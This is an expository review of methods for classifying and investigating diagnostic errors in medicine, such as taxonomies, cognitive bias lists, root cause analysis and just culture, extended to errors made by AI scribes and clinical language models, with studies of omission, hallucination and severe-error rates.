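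All of this depends on doctors' memories, because Schiff and colleagues had no access to the patients' records. Choosing one main failure was also difficult. If a doctor doesn't order a test because they never thought of the disease, the error belongs under both testing and assessment. Two of the investigators classified 60 cases separately and agreed only moderately on where the process broke down (kappa = 0.58).

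Later studies let reviewers record several failures per case, which changes the results a great deal. In Swiss hospitals, Marx and colleagues found a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis in 77% of patients with an error, while in Schiff's study it was the main failure in 19% of cases. The Swiss reviewers recorded an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error, but these weren't all separate causes.

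In one case, a patient had a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. Doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and when the patient's blood pressure fell overnight they suspected a clot in the lungs. The patient had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys the tissue under the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers recorded five failures that come close to describing the same mistake: the doctors misinterpreted the signs in the leg, gave them too little weight, gave a competing diagnosis too much weight, failed to consider the right diagnosis and failed to recognise the urgency.

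The same problem affects attempts to calculate which failure matters most. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, a study of patients under investigation for COVID-19, estimated that 79% of diagnostic errors would disappear if hospitals eliminated problems with clinical assessment. The confidence interval runs from 56% to an impossible 102%. The estimate is also partly circular, since a reviewer who decides that doctors missed a disease will nearly always say that they assessed the patient badly. When the researchers left assessment out of the calculation, the estimates for history, examination and testing were between 20% and 37%.

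The taxonomy is older than AI scribes and has no separate item for a fact that the patient mentioned but that is missing from the record. In the dizziness case, the closest item in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023) is "inaccurate/misinterpreted/overlooked critical piece of history data". That item would cover both a doctor who ignored the sudden onset and software that left it out of the note.

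### The doctor's thinking and the system around it

Mark Graber and colleagues asked a broader question in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005): how often does the fault lie in a doctor's thinking, and how often in the organisation? They collected 100 errors from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports, read the records and interviewed the clinicians where they could. Seven cases were purely "no-fault", with nothing that the clinicians or the hospital had done wrong. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and system factors to 65. Since the two groups together make up the remaining 93 cases, we can work out the overlap:

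- 74 + 65 − 93 = 46 cases had both kinds of factor
- 74 − 46 = 28 had only cognitive factors
- 65 − 46 = 19 had only system factors

The most common system factors were inefficient processes and problems with policies, procedures, teamwork and communication. Doctors' cognitive errors were mostly in putting the information together. The single most common cause was premature closure, when a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

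Graber's 100 cases weren't typical errors, since 90 of the patients were injured and 33 died. The figures are also easy to misread. *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) includes a frequently cited estimate that cognitive factors alone account for up to 28% of diagnostic errors. That matches 28 of Graber's cases, but it leaves out the 46 in which cognitive and system factors both played a part.

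### Lists of cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a predictable way in which people's judgment departs from good reasoning. Psychologists first described most of them in experiments on students. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, brought them into the study of diagnosis in the early 2000s with a list of biases that affect doctors. Besides premature closure, three come up often:

- **Anchoring** is giving too much weight to something learned early and holding on to it as new information arrives.
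- **Search satisficing** is ceasing to look after finding one abnormality. In one experiment, radiologists who had spotted an artificial nodule on a chest scan failed to notice a second.
- **Availability bias** is judging a disease more likely because a similar case comes easily to mind.

To use such a list, an investigator looks through the case for points where the doctor's reasoning fits one of the descriptions. In the case of the infected leg, the record alone doesn't show whether the doctors anchored on erysipelas, stopped considering other diagnoses too early, or had a recent patient with a blood clot in mind.

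Lists of biases are inconsistent. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a primer from UCSF CODEX, a diagnosis centre in San Francisco, defines anchoring and premature closure separately. A table from AHRQ PSNet, the US agency's patient safety website, treats them as one bias. The table also illustrates availability bias with a case that would be an equally good example of anchoring, in which doctors treated a patient with crushing chest pain for a heart attack despite indications of a tear in the aorta.

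### Bias or missing knowledge?

Many specialists think biases are the main cause of diagnostic errors. Ely, Graber and Croskerry write in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* that such errors "can often be traced to physicians' cognitive biases and failed heuristics" (mental shortcuts that didn't work). Ginsburg (2025) describes in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* a lecture for first-year emergency medicine trainees that starts from the view that medical errors come largely from faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge.

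The usual explanation is dual process theory. People have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, analytical one. On this account, the fast kind produces bias and the slow kind fails to correct it, so a doctor who slowed down and checked would make fewer errors.

Geoffrey Norman, who studies clinical reasoning at McMaster University in Canada, and his colleagues disagree. They argue that doctors often make diagnostic errors because they don't know enough about the disease or haven't seen enough cases of it, and that thinking harder can't supply the missing knowledge. If they are right, experience should reduce errors and slowing down should make little difference.

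Fairly good evidence suggests that working quickly does not in itself make doctors less accurate. In one study, doctors reached correct diagnoses faster than wrong ones. That could mean that hard cases take longer, but in three experiments researchers told some doctors to be thorough and others to be quick, and the thorough group was no more accurate. Severe time pressure did cause more errors among novices. The evidence on experience is more mixed. Senior doctors usually make fewer errors than junior trainees, but most studies of practising doctors find that accuracy falls slightly with age.

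Norman and colleagues also found surprisingly little direct research on the role of bias. A systematic review had identified 213 studies of cognitive bias in health care, but they counted only 15 that dealt with diagnostic error, and those covered just seven biases.

The usual experiment on availability bias shows doctors one case and later a similar-looking case with a different diagnosis, to see whether the first misleads them. Staal, Alsma and colleagues used this method with 117 internal medicine trainees to study whether doctors who take longer are more accurate. Such experiments have shown that availability bias can cause misdiagnosis, but they can't show how often it does so in a clinic, because the researchers chose the cases to be misleading. A recent case can also help. In two dermatology studies, seeing an earlier example of the same disease made doctors more accurate.

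Graber's finding that faulty knowledge was uncommon may be weaker evidence against Norman than it seems, because a reviewer can see from a record that a doctor stopped looking but can't easily see what the doctor didn't know. If the doctors treating the infected leg had never seen early necrotising fasciitis, they would have settled on erysipelas and looked no further. A reviewer would have called this premature closure, a label that doesn't explain why they stopped looking.

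Stopping early is also often right. Amoretti and Lalumera give the example of a patient with the textbook signs of appendicitis in a busy emergency department, where a quick match to the typical case is usually correct and gets the patient to surgery sooner. The same habit fails when an unusual disease looks like a common one. We would need to know how often doctors stop early and are right before we could say that stopping early causes errors, and studies that collect only errors leave out those cases.

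Norman and colleagues accept that biases and gaps in knowledge probably both contribute to diagnostic errors, but say that existing research can't show how they interact. The dispute affects training, because a hospital will teach doctors to watch their own thinking if it blames bias, or teach them more about diseases if it blames gaps in knowledge.

### Reviewers who know the outcome

Zwaan, Monteiro, Norman and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether doctors could identify biases. They gave 37 physicians a list of biases and eight written cases, each describing how a doctor had worked up a patient. Half the cases ended by implying that the doctor's diagnosis was correct, and half by implying that it was wrong. Each case's work-up was the same whichever ending it had.

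The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present, and their agreement was hardly better than chance (kappas from 0.000 to 0.044).

This is a small study of written cases, but the effect is large. It casts doubt on any count of biases by reviewers who knew the diagnosis was wrong, including the count in Graber's 2005 study. Biases may still affect diagnosis, but reviewers can't reliably find them afterwards.

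Schiff's kappa of 0.58 suggests that reviewers agree much better about where a process failed than about which bias was involved. The comparison is rough because Schiff's two reviewers were investigators on the project that developed the taxonomy, while Zwaan's 37 physicians worked alone from a list. DEER doesn't remove hindsight either, because a reviewer who decides that a doctor gave a competing diagnosis "too much weight" usually already knows which diagnosis was right.

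### Root cause analysis

Hospitals adopted root cause analysis from engineering in the 1990s. Most health systems now require it for investigating serious events, according to *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*. A small team studies one event in depth to find the conditions that made it possible, rather than who was to blame.

*Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* sets out four steps for an investigation. A team first collects records and interviews the people involved. It then charts the events in order, including those that seemed minor, such as a relative noticing swelling and dark urine before a nursing home resident's heart attack. The team uses the chart to identify the underlying causes, and finally recommends changes.

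Two simple tools help with the third step. In a fishbone diagram, the problem is the fish's head and each bone is a category of possible causes, such as staff, equipment or communication. The team uses the "five whys" technique to find causes within each category. As *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* explains, the team keeps asking why something happened until it reaches a cause that, if corrected, should stop the problem from recurring.

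Schiff's appendicitis case shows how this goes further than DEER. The doctors missed the appendicitis because the radiologist found nothing on the CT scan. He found nothing because he specialised in ultrasound and lacked the skills to read CT scans. The doctor who reported the case didn't say why he was reading one, but an investigator would ask who drew up the rota and whether anyone could have called a colleague. The patient also couldn't give a clear history, which goes on another bone of the diagram. The team would ask whether a relative or an earlier record could have provided one.

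Critics have three main complaints, the first of which is about the solutions that investigations recommend. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* describes a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which the most common results of root cause analyses were training and reminders about policy. Redesigning the process, which is more likely to last, was rare. So investigations that were meant to look past individuals often ended by trying to fix them. In the appendicitis case, the equivalent would be sending the radiologist on a CT course and leaving the rota as it was.

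The second complaint is that the name encourages people to look for a single cause at the start of a single chain. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health services, reports that teams rarely find root causes there and that the method is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide. The complaint is partly unfair, because a fishbone diagram has room for many causes and teams using the four-step method expect to find more than one. It applies more to the "five whys", because a team that starts with the CT scan ends at the rota but may never get there if it starts with the history.

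The third and most serious complaint is that, after about three decades, there is little evidence that root cause analysis prevents repeat events. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* notes a lack of rigorous research on its effectiveness, and *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, from 2026, reports continuing doubts about whether it prevents recurrence. A single hospital will struggle to tell whether an investigation worked. If a certain kind of event happens there once every five years on average, the hospital would have about a 67% chance of going the next two years without another, even if the investigation changed nothing.

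### RCA² and England's replacement

The National Patient Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, tried to fix root cause analysis with *RCA2* (2015), short for "root cause analyses and actions". According to *RCAs become RCA2s under new NPSF guidelines* (2015), the guidelines keep people who were directly involved in the event out of the analysis and ask the team to report back to whoever reported the problem.

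The main addition is a ranking of solutions by strength. A strong action, such as replacing a hospital's revolving doors with powered sliding doors to prevent falls, changes the surroundings so that people no longer have to remember anything. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* classifies an updated policy on communicating test results as a weaker action, and recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for every analysis.

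The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals. Its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* also require a measure for each action. A process measure shows whether the hospital made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether the change worked.

This addresses the complaint about weak solutions better than the complaint about evidence. A team can choose a strong action for the wrong cause, and only the outcome measure would show the mistake. Strong actions are also harder to find for diagnosis than for falls, because changing a building won't make a doctor consider necrotising fasciitis. The nearest equivalents are changes to software and workflow, such as keeping an abnormal result on a doctor's screen until someone has dealt with it.

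England went further in 2022, when the National Health Service replaced its rules on "serious incidents" with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. The old rules required hospitals to investigate every such incident, usually with a root cause analysis. Hospitals now decide in advance which kinds of event they can learn most from and investigate those in depth. For others they can use something quicker, such as a structured discussion among the staff who were there. This should leave time for better investigations, but a family may find that a serious event gets only a brief review because the hospital thinks it already understands events of that kind.

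### The sociotechnical view

The English framework recommends the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with tools and surroundings. The model divides a workplace into people, tasks, tools and technology, the physical environment and the organisation. Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh proposed a similar model for health software in 2010. Its eight parts include the software's content, its screen design, the workflow around it and outside rules and pressures.

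Both models belong to the sociotechnical view, which holds that the parts must be studied together because each changes how the others behave. An investigator who takes this view would reject Graber's question of whether the doctor's thinking or the system was at fault, because the doctor's thinking depends on what the screen shows, how many patients are waiting and what colleagues have written. Schiff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their cases, and cited the missed appendicitis as one that mixed cognitive and system failures.

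In the dizziness case, someone listing biases might say that the doctor stopped considering other diagnoses too early. A sociotechnical investigator would ask whether the software had access to anything besides the note, whether its ranking appeared before the doctor had formed an opinion, and whether the appointment left time to read the draft. Each part may have worked roughly as its designers intended, and the trouble may have come from how the parts combined.

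This approach is weak because it rules out very little. Almost any feature of a clinic can count as a contributing factor, and the models don't measure how much each one mattered. Researchers can find that out only by changing one factor and seeing whether errors fall. They have also struggled to separate the effects of poor software design from those of biases such as anchoring, and few have measured how much mental work a clinician was doing when the error occurred.

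### Just culture

All of these methods need clinicians to say honestly what they did, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment. But a hospital that never punished anyone would have no answer to real misconduct. "Just culture" is an attempt to draw the line. A common version sorts behaviour into three kinds:

- **Honest error:** the person meant to do the right thing and slipped. The hospital supports them and looks for ways to make the slip less likely.
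- **Risky habit:** the person took a shortcut whose danger they no longer noticed or thought was justified. The hospital coaches them and removes whatever made the shortcut attractive.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew that the risk was serious and unjustified and took it anyway. The hospital may discipline them.

The patient's outcome isn't supposed to affect the choice. Zwaan's experiment suggests that this will be difficult, since the physicians in it found twice as many faults in the same work when the outcome was bad. One safeguard is to ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation.

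If the doctor in the dizziness case read the scribe's draft and didn't notice that the sudden onset was missing, that was an honest error. If the doctor had stopped reading drafts because they were nearly always right, that was a risky habit. Disciplining one doctor would leave the habit in place if most colleagues had done the same. If the doctor knew that the scribe had been leaving out important symptoms and signed the note unread anyway, the hospital could reasonably call that reckless.

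## How can AI errors in clinical work be classified?

A hospital has to classify its AI errors before it can do much about them, because an AI scribe that omits symptoms needs a different fix from a chatbot that invents a drug dose. The DEER taxonomy classifies errors by the stage of diagnosis at which they occur, but it has no categories for software faults. To fill this gap, some researchers describe the fault in the AI's output, such as a missing or invented fact, while others borrow the names of human biases, such as anchoring.

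### Four kinds of faulty output

Hose, Handley and colleagues, in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, first ask whether an error arose in what went into the AI system or in what came out, and then choose a specific type. They work at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, from the same research centre, define four types of output error:

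| Type | Meaning | Example from a scribe's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | The examination section doesn't say which ear |
| Addition | The output includes inappropriate or irrelevant information | The note mentions a medicine for flare-ups that the patient hadn't talked about |
| Wrong output | The output is incorrect | The note links the contrast dye to the wrong test |
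| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but doesn't belong there | The note dwells on steroid injections that don't matter |

Hose and colleagues tried their scheme on chatbots and an AI scribe. In the chatbots' answers to 27 medical questions from patients, they found 45 errors, of which 42% were omissions, and they rated a quarter of the errors as highly significant. In the scribe's notes, they found 66 errors, of which 83% were omissions, and they gave none of the errors the highest rating.

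The scribe figures match those for one of two commercial products that Biro and colleagues tested. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which a researcher and a junior doctor read aloud while the scribe listened. Two doctors read each script, so each product produced 22 notes. The first product made 66 errors, or three per note, and the second made 61. A smaller share of the second product's errors were omissions (54%), but 25% were irrelevant or misplaced text, compared with 6% for the first. Doctors using the first product mainly have to look for missing information, but those using the second also have to deal with more text that is irrelevant or in the wrong place.

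Omissions are probably harder to find than wrong statements. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement by reading it, but has to remember the conversation to notice an omission, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

The test was small, with only eleven scripts, and Hose and colleagues conclude only that their scheme works for output errors. The half of the scheme that covers input errors still needs testing. It matters most for decision support, which may give a wrong answer because a person or another AI tool supplied an incomplete note.

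### Checking notes sentence by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written notes with transcripts one sentence at a time. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which develops software for writing clinical notes. Their scheme is called CREOLA, after their review platform. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the notes from transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations. The team ran 18 experiments, mostly with different instructions or procedures, and each produced 25 notes.

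Two doctors checked every note against its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it had no counterpart in the note. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

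| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The hallucination rate of 1.47% and the omission rate of 3.45% have different denominators, so comparing them understates how much more common omissions were. Notes averaged about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues stress that a single hallucination was more likely than a single omission to be major, but omissions made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. A hospital that checked its scribe only for invented content would miss most of the errors that could change a patient's care.

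CREOLA divides hallucinations into four kinds. Fabrications, which had no basis in the transcript, made up 43%, and negations, which contradicted a relevant fact, made up 30%. The rest mixed unrelated topics (17%) or gave a cause that nobody had stated (10%). It divides omissions by subject into the current problem, the patient's history, and explanations and plans. The current problem accounted for 55% of the major omissions, and the sudden onset in the dizziness case would fall in this category.

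The team counted each type of error separately, so they could see how a change in the instructions affected each one. One revision told the model to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to write "unknown" where the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another series of experiments, the notes needed a fixed structure that electronic records can read. Rules on style and headings cut major omissions from 61 to 0, while hallucinations hardly changed (from 4 to 3).

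The team also tried having the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the notes. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier set of instructions.

The team compared instructions on the same consultations, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the instructions to those conversations. Newer models may also respond differently, but a hospital or vendor can repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. The comparison can also include clinicians. When they wrote notes from the transcripts, they produced slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions.

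CREOLA also grades risk, using a grid based on medical device standards that combines the severity of the possible harm with how often the error appears in drafts. The grid doesn't account for whether a doctor would correct the error, so an obvious invented detail and an omission that nobody would notice can get the same grade.

### Categories that fit the task

Both schemes would need changes for other kinds of text. A document that explains cancer treatment to a patient has to add explanations that the doctors' report leaves out, such as what a mutation is. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* covers such documents and criticises schemes that count every addition as an error. Its own scheme has four types of error (factual, omission, noise and language) and grades severity separately.

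Categories can also overlap. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* is the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents in which the treating physician sorts errors into seven categories. An incorrect diagnosis counts as a factual error and an unsupported diagnosis as a hallucination, but an invented diagnosis is usually both. Two hospitals could report different hallucination rates for identical documents unless they agreed on which category takes priority.

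Researchers often save time by having another AI model assign the error categories. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), which tests AI answers to clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, shows how this can fail. Three people commented freely on 50 items without seeing the AI judge's categories. They flagged unsupported content in five items that the judge hadn't labelled as hallucinations. In six items, which may overlap with those five, they found answers that broke the standard format for a nutrition diagnosis, most often by reading the "S" in its abbreviation as "solution" instead of "sign/symptom". The judge had no category for this error. A fixed list can't cover errors that its designers didn't foresee, so any form for recording AI errors needs space for free text.

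### Borrowing the names of human biases

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, wanted to classify faulty reasoning as well as faulty answers. They had GPT-4 answer questions about real cancer notes and write out its reasoning step by step. Two annotators looked for the first step that went wrong and worked through a tree of questions to find its label. Three of the labels are names of human biases:

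- **Anchoring:** did the model go wrong by emphasising a single piece of information?
- **Confirmation bias:** did it fail to check whether the information was appropriate for the answer?
- **Premature closure:** did it reach an appropriate answer without enough evidence?

The annotators found errors in 23.1% of GPT-4's responses, a figure mainly of historical interest because the model is long out of date. The results partly support the classification scheme itself. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa = 0.85 to 0.89). Among 487 responses recommending care for prostate cancer, those with reasoning errors departed from guidelines more often, and clinicians rated them as worse for the patient.

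However, the names have changed meaning in the move from medicine to AI. In medicine, confirmation bias means favouring evidence that supports a first idea and discounting the rest. Kenaston and colleagues describe it that way in their discussion, but their annotators only had to find a missing check to apply the label. Graber found premature closure to be the most common cause of wrong diagnoses, but Kenaston and colleagues use the term for a model that reached a suitable answer too easily.

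Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, applied a version of Croskerry's categories to newer models. They wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each with three rounds, from a first appointment to long-term treatment. The test was "agentic", meaning that the model had to decide what to do next. In each round it asked for one piece of information at a time until it was ready to give a diagnosis and a plan. The best of 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%.

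Full written reasoning was available for 17 of the models, so their 1,008 evaluations (each one model on one round of one case) could be checked for biases. Errors appeared in 89 evaluations (8.8%), most commonly search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. With only about 60 evaluations per model, error rates ranged from 1.7% (one evaluation) for three models to 26.7% (16 evaluations) for the worst.

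The 8.8% is much lower than the rate of wrong answers. Braitsch and colleagues left out wrong diagnoses, missed findings and incomplete work-ups because they had measured these in other ways. Across all 32 models, 49% of diagnoses were fully correct in the first round and 42% in the last. Most of the imperfect answers therefore had no bias label.

The labels also came from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 evaluations, which at a rate of 8.8% would contain only four or five with errors. Kenaston and colleagues had also tried older AI models as evaluators. Those models were fairly good at detecting that an answer contained an error, but on answers with errors they matched the human classification only 25% to 35% of the time. Asking about one type of error at a time raised the best result to 44%.

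### A cause or a resemblance?

Braitsch and colleagues report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring" in their models, based partly on how the diagnoses changed between rounds. Of the 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 were no longer fully correct by the third.

But the correct answer had become more demanding by then. In one case, models first diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and later rightly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia. They lost marks because they didn't give the full subtype and risk group. The models had given up their first diagnosis, which an anchored doctor would have kept.

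Many models also did not request the results they needed. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when detailed genetic results became available. A model that never received a genetic result can't have given it too little weight. "Search satisficing" describes this error better but doesn't explain why the models stopped requesting information. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models may lose track of facts in the middle of a long conversation, or that their training consists mostly of complete cases in which nobody has to request anything. Shorter inputs would address the first problem, and different training would address the second.

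A model's written reasoning may not show whether it anchored, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, avoided this problem by defining anchoring as failure on cases in which the first findings were misleading. They picked 24 such emergency cases and tested six models, which failed at rates of 6.9% to 26.4%. However, the three models that did worst on these cases also did worst on rare diseases, with failure rates of 28.8% to 37.9%, so they may have been weaker at diagnosis in general rather than more prone to anchoring.

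To tell the difference, researchers would need to give a model the same case with the misleading finding removed or moved to the end. If the answer improved, the finding or its position would be part of the cause. This test is much easier to run on software than on doctors, who remember the first version. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' accuracy changed when the same clinical information came in a different order, so some errors that look like anchoring probably depend on order.

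Chance also plays a part. Liu and colleagues gave each of 54 cases to each model three times. For 34 combinations of case and model, at least one answer was dangerous, but in 31 of these only one or two of the three answers were. In one case, a 76-year-old man seemed to have had a stroke but had a tear in his aorta, so blood thinners or clot-dissolving drugs could have killed him. Two models reasoned correctly in two attempts but recommended such drugs in the other. The misleading findings may have made the dangerous answer more likely, but they were the same every time, so they can't explain why only one attempt failed.

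Amoei and colleagues conclude that errors by doctors and AI can share a label but have different mechanisms. They add that a shared label doesn't show whether doctors and AI will fail on the same patients. A hospital that wants an AI tool to catch its doctors' mistakes would have to test both on the same cases.

### The case for shared labels

The names of biases are convenient for classifying AI errors because clinicians already use them. *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* describes a course in which 24 trainee doctors presented cases and looked for biases in their own decisions. They found an average of 3.7 per case, most often anchoring. These doctors would quickly understand a report that an AI tool had "anchored" on a patient's first symptom. Imperial College London's *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* argues more broadly that primary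 care should classify and report AI errors using the principles it already applies to human error, so that staff don't treat AI errors as technical glitches.

Consistency is another point in favour. Kenaston's annotators agreed with each other far more than the physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' experiment did, though the annotators had the advantage of answering fixed questions. But agreement only shows that people applied the same rule. Two annotators can agree that a model put too much weight on one fact without knowing why it did. Hindsight could also influence anyone who knows that an AI's answer was wrong, as it influenced Zwaan's physicians.

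AI and physician errors can also be classified using shared categories other than biases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, used five: lack of knowledge, ignoring key clues, misinterpreting them, inadequate reasoning and refusing to answer. They gave 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms to seven models and 22 gastroenterologists. Raters classified 928 wrong answers from the models with good agreement (kappa = 0.859). Lack of knowledge accounted for 64.3% of the physicians' errors but at most 4.2% of those made by the three best models, whose errors came mostly from ignoring or misinterpreting clues.

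This comparison is more useful for finding possible remedies than the label "anchoring" is, because it suggests that giving those models more textbooks would have helped little. But it isn't quite fair, because five of the physicians classified their own errors and could say that they had never heard of a disease, whereas the models' raters could judge only from the text.

### Does the label help to find a fix?

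The usual advice to a doctor who anchors is to slow down and consider alternatives. The nearest equivalent for an LLM is to reason at length before answering, but Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 are both reasoning models, yet they had the highest failure rates on the cases with misleading findings. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, failed much less often than the closely related DeepSeek V3.1 (6.9% against 22.2%), but other differences in their training could explain this.

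Braitsch and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which researchers assigned some AI agents to argue against the diagnosis. Accuracy on difficult cases rose from 0% to 76%, which is some evidence that a remedy for human bias can work on AI. But if every first answer was wrong, changing answers could not have lowered accuracy, and a second opinion would probably also catch errors unrelated to bias.

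Looking for the technical source of an error can lead to a more specific remedy than naming a bias would. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as audio during simulated medication history-taking. An audio-only scribe can't record what is printed on a medicine box unless somebody reads it out, and adding video reduced omissions. The scribe with video still got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and 36 of these were incorrect entries, such as a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies.

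Bias labels are therefore useful for describing what an error looked like, and a reviewer could put them in a free-text comment. The reviewer shouldn't enter one as the error's cause unless somebody has tested that cause.

### A record in five parts

A hospital that wants to learn from an AI error needs to record where in the diagnostic process it happened, what was wrong with the output, what may have gone wrong technically, what the clinician did about it and whether the patient was harmed. Staff need to be able to answer "unknown", or they will guess. The technical entry should include the software version, because a vendor may update the model without changing the product's name.

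The dizziness case contains two AI errors, so it needs two linked records:

| | Scribe's note | Decision support's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of diagnosis | History | Assessment |
| Type of AI error | Omission: the sudden onset is missing | Wrong output: inner-ear disease comes first |
| Suspected technical source | Speech recognition missed the words, or the model dropped them from the summary | Incomplete input from the scribe's note |
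| Clinician's response | Left the gap in the note; unknown whether the doctor read the draft | Agreed with the ranking |
| Harm | Possible six-day delay in diagnosing a stroke; effect on recovery unknown | The same possible delay |

The link matters because later software also relies on the scribe's note. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) calls scribes a "gateway technology" for this reason. An engineer who saw only the second record might try to improve the ranking, but the next incomplete note could cause the same problem.

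Each of the other schemes would miss part of this case. DEER wouldn't show whether the doctor or the scribe had lost the detail. The MedStar scheme could record the omission and the wrong ranking, and perhaps the incomplete input. But its categories describe the AI system, so it would leave out the doctor's agreement.

CREOLA would count the missing onset as a major omission only if the word "suddenly" was in the transcript. If speech recognition had missed the word, the note would match the transcript, and the reviewers would need the original recording to find the error. CREOLA also has no category for the ranking, because the ranking isn't a summary of a conversation.

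A reviewer using bias labels might say that the decision support software closed the case too early, although it had no information that the dizziness began suddenly. It would be fair to criticize the software for not warning that the note didn't say how the dizziness began. If its designers meant it to ask for missing information, its failure to ask should be recorded as an omission.

The clinician's response can change the outcome without changing the AI error. If the doctor had added the sudden onset to the note before the decision support system read it, the scribe's error would still be classified under the same stage, type and suspected source, but the case would be a near miss. The hospital would have just as much reason to fix the scribe.

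## How often do clinical AI tools err, and how can the rate be estimated?

Published error rates for clinical AI range from under 1% to more than 80%. As with diagnostic errors, much of the variation comes from what researchers counted. Some give an AI model test cases and mark its answers, while others check what a tool produced for real patients. A hospital most needs to know how many errors reached a patient. Studies report that figure least often, because researchers have to find out what the clinician did with the output and what happened next.

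### Errors on test cases

NOHARM tests how much harm an AI system's advice could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect patients' identities. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a certain test or starting a certain drug, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A model should recommend actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as a potentially severe error only if all three physicians considered the harm severe.

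The current results cover 20 recent LLMs and four clinical AI tools, tested in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which search medical literature before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. (An earlier version of the study put the share of omissions at 76.6%, and Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, still quoted that figure in July.)

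For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who never recommended anything. It made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. In the other 63% of cases, then, no omission could count as severe. If all of the best system's severe errors were omissions, it made them in about 8% of the cases where a severe omission was possible (2.9 / 37).

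Requiring three physicians to agree on severity lowers these rates, but the LLM that marks the answers raises them by often counting an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The rates therefore describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing else.

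Wu and colleagues count 1,100 tasks in NOHARM, but 1,000 of these are variants of the 100 cases, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, which are a good test of stability but add little information about how a model would handle other illnesses.

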